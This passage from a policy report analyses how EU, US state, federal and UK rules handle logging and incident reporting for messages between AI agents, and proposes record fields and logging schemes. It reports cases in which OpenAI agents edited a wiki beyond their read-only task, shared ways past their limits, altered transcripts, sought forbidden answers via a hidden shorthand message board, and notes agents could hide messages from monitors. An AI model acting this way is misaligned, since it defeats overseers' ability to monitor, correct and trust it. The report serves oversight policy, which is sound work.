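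The causal link is hard to establish when a group of agents is involved. If the CV filter and the diploma agent together reject every applicant from one country, each provider can reasonably suspect the other's system, and perhaps neither will conclude that it has to report.

### What the Omnibus postponed

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety law covers, such as toys and lifts. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly.

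Article 73 is in a different chapter, which still takes effect on 2 August 2026. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the chapter containing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Companies will probably have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

Chapter V of the Act, which already applies, covers general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT, however they are used. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required companies that provide the most capable of these models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty applies only to incidents that meet the Act's definition of serious.

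Article 2 of the Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Both of OpenAI's cases occurred at this pre-market stage.

### The draft logging standards

Article 12 does not specify which events belong in a log, so the European Commission asked standards bodies to supply the detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are drafting prEN 18229-1, and the international bodies ISO and IEC are drafting ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international text provides the technical foundation and the European text connects it to the AI Act. A company that follows the European standard would gain a presumption of conformity, so authorities would assume its logs satisfy the law unless they had evidence to the contrary.

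Neither standard was final in June 2026, when Smith wrote. The international one, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, had reached its last draft before publication. It covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European one, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out in May for enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. A catalogue entry gives its publication date as 30 May 2027, about six months before companies with Annex III systems need it.

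The draft's headings on events to log follow the purposes in Article 12. They cover hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after sale and support for deployers, with a separate part on biometric identification. No heading covers exchanges with other AI systems. Companies might still have to log such exchanges if their risk assessor considers other agents, because the draft relies on a companion standard for risk management and provides for continual reassessment of which events to log. If the assessor treats the CV filter as working alone, its conversations with the diploma agent will probably not be logged.

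CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if its enquiry goes well. The drafting committee then saves the comments for the next version. The organisations call this exceptional and temporary. If the logging draft takes that route, a national body that asks for a clause on messages between agents may have to wait for the second edition.

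### Reporting clocks in three American states

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, regardless of what the models are used for. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus among state bills that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Developers must also report incidents. California's law has no equivalent of Article 12, so a developer there could lawfully report an incident without having kept a log that explains it.

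California's law has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell law enforcement or a public safety agency within 24 hours, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG.

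Four kinds of event count:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The deception clause is the most relevant to coordination because it requires no victim. Agents that agreed on a code to keep their developer from reading their messages might fall under it. However, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a catastrophe involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage.

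California also requires large developers to send the Office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This is one of the few requirements through which a government could learn about agents used only inside a company. The developer decides what its assessment covers, so a message board like the one at OpenAI would appear only if the assessors thought it contributed to catastrophic risk.

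New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, compared the New York bill with California's law and objected to the gap between their reporting deadlines. The bill CCIA reviewed gave developers 72 hours from when they knew or reasonably believed that an incident had occurred. It also defined critical harm differently from California's law, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. According to KPMG's summary, the law uses California's term "critical safety incident", and developers report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

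Illinois enacted its law in mid-2026 and modelled it on California's and New York's. The state's emergency management agency administers it in consultation with the attorney general. The California and New York deadlines differ by 12 days, so developers should check the Illinois deadline in the statute.

The future of all three laws is uncertain. KPMG warns that a federal executive order or the White House's policy framework for AI could lead to challenges or override some of them. It also considers the possibility that the states' requirements are similar enough to become a national standard in practice.

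### Two bills in Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the chairs of relevant committees. It would also decide which models the law covers and, after consulting developers and other experts, what must be reported. Whether the bill would cover coordination between AI agents therefore depends on thresholds the department has not set.

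The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is broader. It would require developers of frontier models to disclose details of those models, draw up plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Companies that only use AI tools built by others would have the lightest duties. That division suits harms that come from one powerful model, but the agents that would deal with each other in commerce belong to the companies with the lightest duties.

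As of 17 September, the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Jay Obernolte, who is leading the wider package of AI bills, hoped for a hearing in November and said the package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo said the same day that he had not yet seen a serious AI bill reach the floor. If passed, the bill could reduce what states can demand, since Representative Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that it would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

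### The British regulators' position

Britain has no statute on AI agents. Four regulators coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition and consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises financial firms, the Information Commission's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, and Ofcom regulates communications. The DRCF's March foresight paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), states their shared view that agents "do not fall outside existing UK regimes". A company is just as responsible for complying with the law when its agent acts autonomously.

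The paper uses an online shop's AI assistant as its example. Data protection rules apply because the assistant handles customers' details. Financial rules could apply if it recommends store credit, online safety rules if it searches several websites, and consumer law if it affects whether a customer gets a refund. Competition law could apply if its activities amounted to collusion. A single agent can therefore fall under all four regulators.

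The paper's full discussion describes traceable logs as a priority that follows from duties to keep records and explain decisions, although its summary goes further and says that ICO rules "require traceable logs". People whose data the agent processes should be able to get an explanation from these logs. The FCA has no specific requirements for AI agents. The paper also warns readers not to take it as an indication of current or future policy, so a company could not be in breach of the paper itself.

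The regulators followed this on 30 October with a joint statement, DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which describes how existing law applies to personal agents, which act for individual users. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the questions the statement asks businesses, including how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them, how they give it permission, how firms disclose commercial interests behind its recommendations, who is responsible for mistakes, and how consumers can put things right. These questions are about one agent and its user, so a travel company could answer them all well and still keep no record of what its agent agreed with the booking agent.

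The regulators then wrote to ministers on 16 November about the launch of personal agents in Britain, including Meta's Muse (DRCF, 2026). Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that by 24 November Meta had changed its consumer terms after talks with the CMA and agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting arrangement with the ICO. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the FCA told financial firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have, and to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and what it has permission to do. The guidance on customers' agents comes closest to a rule about agents from different companies interacting, but it does not cover what the agents communicate to each other.

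### The rules side by side

The table shows four things a regulator would want to know about each rule. "Only in an incident" means that nobody has to record or report the messages unless they are part of an event serious enough to meet the rule's definition of an incident.

| Rule | Does it apply now? | Does it reach messages between agents? | Does it reach agents still in training or testing? | Who receives the record? |
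|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13, 19 and 26 (logs) | No. From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | If relevant to risk or monitoring | Only real-world testing | The companies keep it, and authorities can request it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (incidents) | In practice probably from December 2027 | Only in an incident | Only real-world testing | National market surveillance authority |
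| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable models) | Yes, since August 2025 | Only in an incident | Doubtful before the model is on the market | The EU's AI Office |
| California | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | Only in an incident, which can include deceiving the developer | Yes | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | From 1 January 2027 | Only in an incident | Probably, if it follows California | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
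| Illinois | Enacted in mid-2026 | Only in an incident | Probably, if it follows California | The emergency management agency administers the law |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | No, a bill | Depends on future thresholds | Depends on future thresholds | Commerce Department, then Congress for the gravest cases |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill | No known duty outside incidents | Depends on the final text | The public and independent reviewers, for some of the information |
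| Existing UK law | Yes | If they contain personal data or affect consumers | If training or testing uses personal data | The people concerned and the regulators, mostly on request |

No rule in the table requires a company to record messages just because agents exchanged them. Nearly all reports go to governments, and none of the rules clearly entitles website owners to a warning when agents are using their sites.

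### The wiki case under each rule

The German wiki is a useful test because the agents organised themselves in public and caused little visible damage.

The AI Act's logging articles would not have helped in June 2026 because they had not taken effect. They would probably not help in 2028 either. Annex III does not list answering research questions, and the research exemption would apply because OpenAI was training or testing the agents. A regulator could argue that agents editing a live website were being tested in the real world, which the exemption does not cover. That argument would be difficult to make because the Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it conforms to the Act. OpenAI intended the agents to read the web, not to write to it.

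Articles 73 and 55 depend on serious harm. Unwanted pages took up a moderator's time and cluttered a little-used site, which would be hard to call serious harm to property. Nobody has reported injuries or a breach of fundamental rights.

California's deception clause comes closer to applying. The agents shared techniques for getting past their limits, and a prosecutor might describe that as subverting OpenAI's controls. But they were trying to evade intervention by the wiki's moderator, not by their developer. It would also be hard to show that sharing answers to research questions materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could defend a decision not to report, at least based on what outsiders have published. Its internal records might show something worse, but the law lets the company judge them first.

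New York's law was not yet in force. Neither it nor the Illinois law seems likely to lead to a different result if it follows California's definition. Moran introduced his bill four days after the visits from OpenAI's addresses. If the bill had already been law, the result would have depended on whether the Commerce Department had set a threshold for agents that communicate without permission. The British rules protect people in the UK, and nothing published about the wiki shows an effect on British consumers or their personal data.

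If the wiki had counted as a reportable incident everywhere and OpenAI had known of it on 21 June, the report would have been due on 24 June under New York's 72-hour deadline, on 28 June under Moran's seven-day deadline, and on 6 July under the 15-day deadlines in California and Europe. All three dates are at least 60 days before the public found out. The shortest deadline would have brought the report only 12 days sooner than the longest, and the agents had already been posting for 28 days before those visits. In cases like this one, a shorter deadline would matter less than a definition that includes the event and a way to notice it earlier.

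It is also unclear when the reporting period would start, because the June visits do not show that anyone responsible for reporting had seen the pages. New York's wording would start the period once the developer had a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, which leaves open whose belief counts.

The researchers who found the posts could also have reported them under California's law, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. The European system lacks this option. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticize the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for offering no structured route for researchers, users or whistleblowers. Such a route could have brought the wiki to an authority without waiting for OpenAI.

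### Whether existing law is enough

The British regulators argue that the law already covers agents. The March paper reports that companies which answered the DRCF's consultation also recognised existing frameworks for governance and accountability, but wanted regulators to clarify how the rules apply. Some found it impractical to monitor every step a group of agents takes, and preferred oversight of outputs and outcomes. On this view, a travel company is liable for making a customer a misleading offer whether an employee, one agent or five agents produced it, and the regulator need not reconstruct how.

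This approach is fast. The CMA and the ICO obtained changes from Meta about a week after the letter to ministers, while Europe's logging duties won't start for another year or more. General duties also apply to products that nobody had imagined when Parliament passed the laws. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, written for the ICO, Malcolm (2026) says the regulator will act against organisations that rush to market without considering privacy risks.

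The results so far are modest, however. They concern one company's terms and one voluntary arrangement, which Meta could presumably leave. In a letter quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the regulators complain that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open". Malcolm accepts that agents raise new questions about how data protection law applies. The ICO does not expect to publish its guidance until spring 2027.

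Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that Europe's draft Article 73 guidelines are written as if every incident involved one system, one occurrence and a simple line from cause to effect. They give three examples that don't fit this description. Pricing programs in Germany's fuel market reacted to one another, and prices rose without any explicit agreement. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems responded to each other so quickly that shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. In a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their plan into small tasks that looked innocent, so Claude carried them out without the full context.

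Only some of these examples involve agents acting on each other. The Anthropic attack had human organisers, and it mainly shows that a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to a serious incident. The trading programs of 2010 were much simpler than today's agents. The fuel market is the closest example, because drivers can pay more even if no single program has malfunctioned.

The dispute is partly about how to read the law. The Act's definition already covers incidents to which a system leads "indirectly", and Commission guidelines interpret the Act but cannot narrow it. An authority could therefore treat two interacting systems as two contributing causes and expect both providers to report. But the critics are right that providers will rely on the guidelines in practice, and if the guidelines discuss only single systems, a provider will probably look only for faults in its own product.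 One change the critics ask for, a sentence in the final guidelines recognising that incidents can arise from interaction, would remove much of the doubt with little effort. It would not address shared habits that have not yet harmed anybody.

The British regulators partly agree with the critics. Their March paper states that harm can arise across a network of agents even if each agent seems benign, which makes the harm difficult to detect or attribute to anyone. It adds that consumers may struggle to work out which organisation to complain to. It suggests that companies map their systems, and that future "transparency agents" might monitor transactions between other agents.

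The regulators are right that existing law could apply if the agents of the twelve travel companies in the earlier example agreed to hide the cheapest fare. Consumer law could hold each company responsible for misleading its customers, and competition law might also apply. But a competition case would probably need the agents' messages as evidence, and no rule described here guarantees that anyone kept them.

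Regulators could close some of that gap without a new statute. The ICO could use its existing arrangement with Meta to ask the company to record which outside agents Muse deals with and what they exchange, as far as data protection law allows. The ICO's guidance for every other company is due in spring 2027, around when CEN and CENELEC expect to publish the European logging standard.

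## Deciding who keeps the record and what goes in it

Anyone drafting a rule that requires companies to keep their agents' messages has to decide which companies it covers, what each record must contain, and how much of the agents' activity must be recorded.

### Five places to make a record

| Who records | What it sees | What it misses | What a duty would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Everything its hosted models read and write, for all its customers | Other developers' models, downloaded models, and what the deployer's software does with an answer | Little per message, but the developer would hold the confidential traffic of competing firms |
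| Deployer | Its own agents' instructions, messages, tool calls and results | Whatever happens inside the other company | Storage, and staff to protect and search it |
| Platform that carries the messages | Every agent that posts there, whichever company runs it | The agents' reasons, private channels, and often the company behind an agent | Small for a marketplace, heavy for a volunteer-run site |
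| Tool or website provider | The actual request and its effect | Why the agent asked, and what it asked elsewhere | Low if the provider already logs requests |
| Computing provider | Who rents machines, how many and for how long | Usually the content, and so whether the machines run agents at all | Low for customer records, high if it has to inspect customers' work |

The OpenAI cases show how two of these records are useful. Outside researchers could count about 18,000 posts on the German wiki because the site kept them, but they could not see why the agents had written them. The investigators of the July message board had both the store's copy of the messages and OpenAI's transcripts, so they could connect a message with the agent's reasoning and the task it was neglecting.

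A record-keeping duty on "the protocol" would often bind nobody, because MCP and A2A are formats and the travel agent sends its A2A message straight to the address on the booking agent's card. There is a middleman only if the companies deal through a marketplace or one of them puts a gateway (software that relays and checks traffic) in front of its agents.

Deployers are best placed to carry the main record-keeping duty because they see the content, they have a contract with the customer, and a regulator can find them. If the deployers on both sides of an exchange keep records, each record can be checked against the other. Tool providers can also confirm what happened. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want tools to record each request as it arrived, not as the agent reported it. Developers could keep records at the lowest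 cost, but a handful of them would then hold records of a large part of the economy's private business. They make more sense as a fallback when a deployer has gone bankrupt or is suspected of lying.

Most deployers buy their agents, and Nugteren points out that they have no standard way to state their logging expectations before they buy or to check afterwards that the agent meets them. A logging duty on deployers therefore needs a matching duty on sellers to build the logging in, as Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

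Within a deployer, either the agent itself or separate software can write the record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed logging format, lets agents with little or no proof of identity write their own records if they declare that they do so. For other agents it recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, because an agent could leave out or change its own entries. OpenAI's agents altered some of the transcripts in July, so this risk is real. Emirdag (2026) objects to any log that the agent's operator controls, since the operator can edit it too. In AGTP-LOG, a design published as an IETF (2026) draft, the organisation running the log signs the entries so that an agent cannot forge them. Each of these safeguards adds a party that somebody must pay and trust.

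### Agents that people run on their own machines

If the customer in Lisbon downloads a model and runs a travel agent on her laptop, the only full log is on the laptop, and she can delete it. The airline sees the agent's requests, but no company sees her instructions. Chan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a user builds one agent from systems that several companies host. Each company sees too little of the activity to be concerned, and a malicious user might choose this arrangement for that reason.

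Airlines and banks could refuse agents that carry no identifier, but an agent can get around this by using the ordinary website as a person would. Refusals would also push honest users towards the few large companies whose agents everyone accepts. Chan and colleagues propose Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates, as a model for free agent identifiers. They also suggest that courts or regulators could consider a user's compliance when deciding liability, so that nobody has to turn away an agent without an identifier.

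Those measures suit private individuals better than a logging duty, which no authority could enforce on millions of laptops. But a business, such as a travel company, that runs a downloaded model on its own servers is still a deployer, and it can keep the same records as a competitor that rents a model from OpenAI. If it rents a very large amount of computing power, the cloud company could also ask for proof that it keeps those records.

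### Nine fields and a sample record

A record should let someone who was not there work out who acted, for whom, with whose permission and with what effect. The table shows the travel company's record of its agent handing the purchase to the booking agent. The names and numbers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Use to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | travel-assistant, copy 17, version 4.2 | Finds everything this copy did |
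| Responsible company | The travel company, with its registration number | Gives someone to question after the agent has stopped |
| Task | Trace number 5521: one economy seat, Lisbon to Berlin, Friday 9 October, under 200 euros | Connects this record with others about the same booking |
| Delegated by, and on what authority | Customer 8841, who approved at 14:02. The agent may spend up to 200 euros until 18:00 | Shows whether the agent exceeded its permission |
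| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:03:07 UTC | Puts records from several companies in order |
| Counterpart | The booking company's agent, its task number 77-310 | Shows who should hold the matching record |
| Message | Full text in file 90412, with a fingerprint of the text | Shows what the agents said |
| Action | Asked the booking agent to buy the ticket | Separates asking from buying |
| Result | Accepted at 14:03:09. Final outcome in a later record | Shows whether the request had any effect |

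The record also needs its own number and the number of the record before it.

Some of these fields are harder to fill in than they look. A company may run hundreds of identical copies of an agent, so a product name alone won't identify a particular copy. Sharif asks for an identifier that stays the same across restarts, plus the software version, so that investigators can match a change in behaviour to an update.

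The company seems an obvious thing to record, yet neither Sharif's format nor the sample records in Kühlewind and Birkholz have a separate field for it. An agent's identifier may still contain a company's web address. IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), the draft minutes of a July meeting, record one participant's objection that login credentials expire and that an audit is only worth building if it identifies who was responsible. He asked who would provide the lasting owner. One answer is a company registration number, which outlasts the agent.

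Permission can change during a task. Suppose the only flight left costs 230 euros and the customer agrees to pay it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would create a record with the old limit, the new limit, and who approved the change. An investigator who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Sharif's format is weakest on the message field, which matters most for detecting collusion. He bars raw inputs and outputs from the record and allows only a hash, a fingerprint computed from the text. Companies may store the text separately. A regulator can use the hash to check that a text is the original, but cannot use it to recover a text that nobody kept. In Sharif's example, a payment agent sends 500 pounds and leaves six records spanning 1.21 seconds. A reader can learn from them that the agent passed a sanctions check and considered two alternatives,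 but not who received the money. This protects privacy, but a regulator could not use such records to tell an agreement about server load from an agreement about fares. A rule should therefore require the company to keep the text and link the record to it, although this works only for messages in words, not for latent messages.

The timing of a record also affects what it can prove. Sharif requires every record to indicate whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk systems, he wants one record before any payment or delegation and another afterwards, because a log written only afterwards cannot show that the agent had permission when it acted.

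The nine fields leave out the agent's reasoning, which Chan and colleagues say a log could include. The reasoning was valuable in July, when it showed that agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. But it is long and likely to contain private details about customers, so a regulator might require it only for high-risk uses.

### One task through three companies

Kühlewind and Birkholz use an example similar to the Lisbon booking. A user asks for a cheap flight, and her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts the airline's. She ends up with a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. She wants a refund but has no way to tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

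If all three companies keep the nine fields, the trail contains five records under trace number 5521:

1. The travel company records the customer's instruction, including the economy seat and the 200-euro limit.
2. It records its request to the booking agent, as in the table above.
3. The booking company records the request it received and points back to record 2.
4. The booking company records its order to the airline's agent.
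5. The airline records the order it received and the ticket it issued.

An investigator then looks for where the limit disappears. If it is in records 2 and 3 but not in record 4, the booking company's agent dropped it. If it is still in record 5, the airline's agent ignored it. The effect of removing one company's log depends on its position in the sequence.

| Company without a log | What is left | What nobody can establish |
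|---|---|---|
| Travel company | Records 3, 4 and 5 | What the customer asked for and allowed |
| Booking company | Records 1, 2 and 5 | Whether its agent dropped the limit or passed the job to a fourth company that did |
| Airline | Records 1 to 4 | Whether the order arrived as the booking company claims, and why the airline's agent issued that ticket |

The booking company can also break the trail, even if it keeps perfect logs, by failing to pass on the trace number. The airline's record then looks like an unrelated order. An investigator can still match a ticket by the passenger's name and flight, but a message between agents that mentions no passenger may leave nothing to match. Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, notes that existing permission systems assume a single organisation and few handovers. A participant in the July meeting similarly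 said that trace numbers, which engineers already attach to requests between a company's own services, work in closed environments but not in open ones.

When both sides of an exchange must log it, failing to pass on trace numbers leaves more gaps in the record than failing to keep logs. Suppose one company in ten keeps no log. An exchange then goes entirely unrecorded only when both sides fail, which happens one time in a hundred. If instead one company in ten doesn't pass on the trace number, a task that goes through three intermediaries keeps its number all the way only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A rule that required companies to store records but not to pass on trace numbers would leave the records of many tasks in disconnected pieces. These figures assume that companies fail independently, which would not be true of two companies that agreed to hide something and both kept no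 log.

Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their design does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record, or of operators who all collude. They describe one option that would reduce the problem, in which each agent's company could send its records to the other company over the connection they already share. The travel company would then hold a copy of the booking company's records before any dispute began. The counterpart field also helps, because record 2 shows that the booking company should have a record 3, and a regulator can ask why if it is missing.

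The design also keeps a list of everyone in the chain, from the customer to the last agent. Each participant adds its name, and nobody may remove one. The list could expose a hidden organiser like the successor agent on the July board, whose orders often went through intermediaries. But the list grows only when an agent passes on formal permission. OpenAI's agents handed out jobs by posting messages on a board, which passes on no permission and so adds nobody to the list. Chan and colleagues also note that there is no method for determining when an agent has created another agent.

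Companies will resist passing the full list on, because it would show every supplier who the others are. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the list at a company's border with a code that means nothing to outsiders. An investigator would then have to ask each company in turn to translate its code, and could not trace the list past a company that had deleted its records.

### Two drafts and their standing

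Both of these proposals are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The draft of 7 September 2026 by Mirja Kühlewind, of the telecoms company Ericsson, and Henk Birkholz, of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, is a plan for several future standards. It has four types of record: interactions (what people and agents say to each other), actions, delegations and changes in permission. Each participant writes its own records, and shared identifiers travel with each request, perhaps in the headers that web requests already carry. Proof of which software was running is optional, as is an independent register that shows a record existed at a certain time. The field names are placeholders, so nobody can build a compatible product from the draft yet.

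*Agent Audit Trail* has one author, Sharif, who works at a company called CyberSecAI. His 19 August version is far more concrete, with twelve mandatory fields and rules for linking each record to the one before. He credits developers who built software on the earlier version with finding gaps in it. The paper's legal claims need care, though. It gives August 2026 as the date the AI Act's logging duties take effect, but the Omnibus has changed that date. It describes ISO/IEC 24970, the international logging standard, as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems. Its compliance checklist includes requirements that the Act sets only for biometric identification.

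Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. Each draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF has adopted neither draft, and the public entry for Sharif's first version lists it as an individual submission. In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to set up a working group on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

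Some of the subject may come up again elsewhere. In non-binding shows of hands at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna, participants in a session on agent communication voted 154 to 51 to form a working group with the proposed charter, but also 124 to 38 that its initial scope was wrong. They disagreed about how much the group should take on, and one wanted the protocol to carry audit signals so that applications could detect misuse. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among others, proposes best practices for using existing standards to establish who agents are and what they are permitted to do. That would help fill in the identifier and authority fields, but it would not create a log.

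A regulator who wrote either audit draft into law today would be relying on a document that may lapse in early 2027. Copying only the list of fields would be much less risky.

### What protocols and monitoring tools record by default

Without a new rule, an investigator would have only the records that the companies' existing software keeps. MCP would help little, because its July 2026 version is retiring the protocol's logging feature and the standard fields in the project's example omit the customer and the deployer. According to a participant in the Vienna meeting, the new version also drops the session number, so a calendar service may no longer be able to tell from the protocol alone that five calls belong to one conversation.

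A2A does better because it has task numbers and states. The IETF minutes also mention a context number shared by agents working towards the same objective. Neither protocol requires anyone to store any of this.

Trace Context, a standard from the web's standards body W3C, gives each request a trace number and a pointer to the previous step. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider it a possible basis but say it would have to be extended to cover identity, delegation and permission. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source toolkit for collecting such traces, had conventions for AI systems that, as of 2025, left out the text of prompts and answers unless a developer chose to include it. That default protects customers, but it also means that a company with good monitoring by ordinary engineering standards may know how many messages two agents exchanged, how long each took and how many failed, without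 knowing what the messages contained.

### Logging everything, logging by risk, or logging at the border

Storage costs give a sense of scale. Sharif estimates 800 to 2,000 bytes for a record with optional fields, and 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year for an agent that produces 10,000 records a day. The table below applies a figure of 1,500 bytes to a busier travel company and assumes the following:

- It handles 10,000 bookings a day, and each takes 30 recorded actions, six of which involve another company.
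- Each internal action adds 10 kilobytes of text, and each message to or from another company adds 2 kilobytes.
- It keeps records for 183 days, about six months, without compressing them.

| What the company logs | Per day | Over six months |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, with full text | 3.0 GB | 540 GB |
| Everything, without text | 0.45 GB | 82 GB |
| By risk: full text for one booking in 20, a single summary record for the rest | 0.16 GB | 30 GB |
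| Only exchanges that cross a company boundary, with text | 0.21 GB | 38 GB |

At an assumed price of 3 cents per gigabyte a month, even the most expensive option costs about 16 dollars a month. The least certain assumption is the amount of text, because some software stores the whole conversation again at every step. Ten times as much text would raise the bill to about 140 dollars a month. Signing records also takes little time, about two milliseconds each by Sharif's estimate. Storage cost is therefore a weak argument against logging for a company like this one. The main costs are protecting the data, answering customers who want it deleted, and paying people to search it.

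The case for logging everything is that nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. The July board began with a one-line request for ideas in a store meant for software packages. No sensible list of risky events would have included that request, but a complete log would have recorded it. Complete logs can still be hard to interpret. Nugteren reports 2025 results from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the best AI system they tested identified the agent responsible for a failed task 53.5% of the time, and the exact step 14.2% of the time. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30% of cases. Newer models may do better. Full logs also collect more private information than selective ones, much of it about customers whose bookings went well.

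Nugteren, like Chan and colleagues, favours keeping records in proportion to risk. Agents that move money or screen job applicants would keep detailed logs, while a restaurant-booking agent would record little. This limits the burden on small firms and most customers, and it fits the way the AI Act already works. But someone has to judge the risk before the agents interact. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), also cited by Nugteren, combined two models that each produced vulnerable software less than 3% of the time alone. Together they did so in 43% of cases. The German wiki is an even harder case for this approach, because its agents were answering research questions and almost any risk scale would have put them near the bottom.

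Border logging would cover only exchanges between companies, where no single firm sees both sides and disputes are most likely. The rule is also easy to check, because the other company should have a matching record of each exchange. If posting on somebody else's website counted as an exchange, the rule would have covered the German wiki, and OpenAI would have had a list of thousands of edits by agents that were only supposed to read. But it would have missed the July board, which OpenAI's agents built on OpenAI's own server. It also gives companies a reason to put their agents under a single operator. If the twelve travel companies all rented their agents from one operator, that operator could claim that the agents' agreement about fares was an internal matter.

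Border logging is the best starting point, with two additions. First, the rule should also cover any place, inside or outside a company, where an agent can leave something that agents working on other tasks will read, which would have included OpenAI's package store. Second, companies should keep the full text of everything for a short period, then delete it unless somebody has raised an alarm. Thirty days would be barely long enough, since OpenAI's staff apparently took four weeks to notice the German wiki. Ninety days would take about 270 gigabytes of storage for the travel company. It would also raise a serious privacy objection, because the company would always hold three months of its customers' conversations with their agents in case a few turned out to matter.

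## Messages between agents that people cannot read

Ninety days of full message text is of little use to an investigator who can't read it. Agents may shorten ordinary language until outsiders can't follow it, as OpenAI's agents did on the message board of July 2026. They may exchange latent messages, some of which never existed as words. They could also hide a message inside text that appears to be about something else, giving a reader no reason to look further.

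### Shorthand on the July board

One agent on the board sent another a request that opened with "zzASK_V8BIGINT392B_FROM_V8REG_OS1608" and continued as one long string of abbreviations, numbers and capitals. Wijk and colleagues explain that V8REG_OS1608 was asking V8BIGINT392B to share details of its research.

Agents posted messages by creating folders in the software store, which probably explains the run-together words. The tool they used to read the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top. The agents also coined terms. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its task's answer by a forbidden route, and they called the scoring system "causal" because they believed it checked how an agent had obtained the answer.

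The investigators identified about 63,000 messages, not counting files, and found entries "difficult to interpret without extensive surrounding context". They first thought PHASEONE was a stage in a project and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

Shorthand is still the easiest of these problems to solve. Many of the words were English, so a rule requiring English would have changed little. The investigators could understand the messages because they also had transcripts showing what each sender was doing at the time. A company can preserve that context by storing each message with its task number and keeping a dated list of unfamiliar terms with an example of each.

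### How a latent message travels

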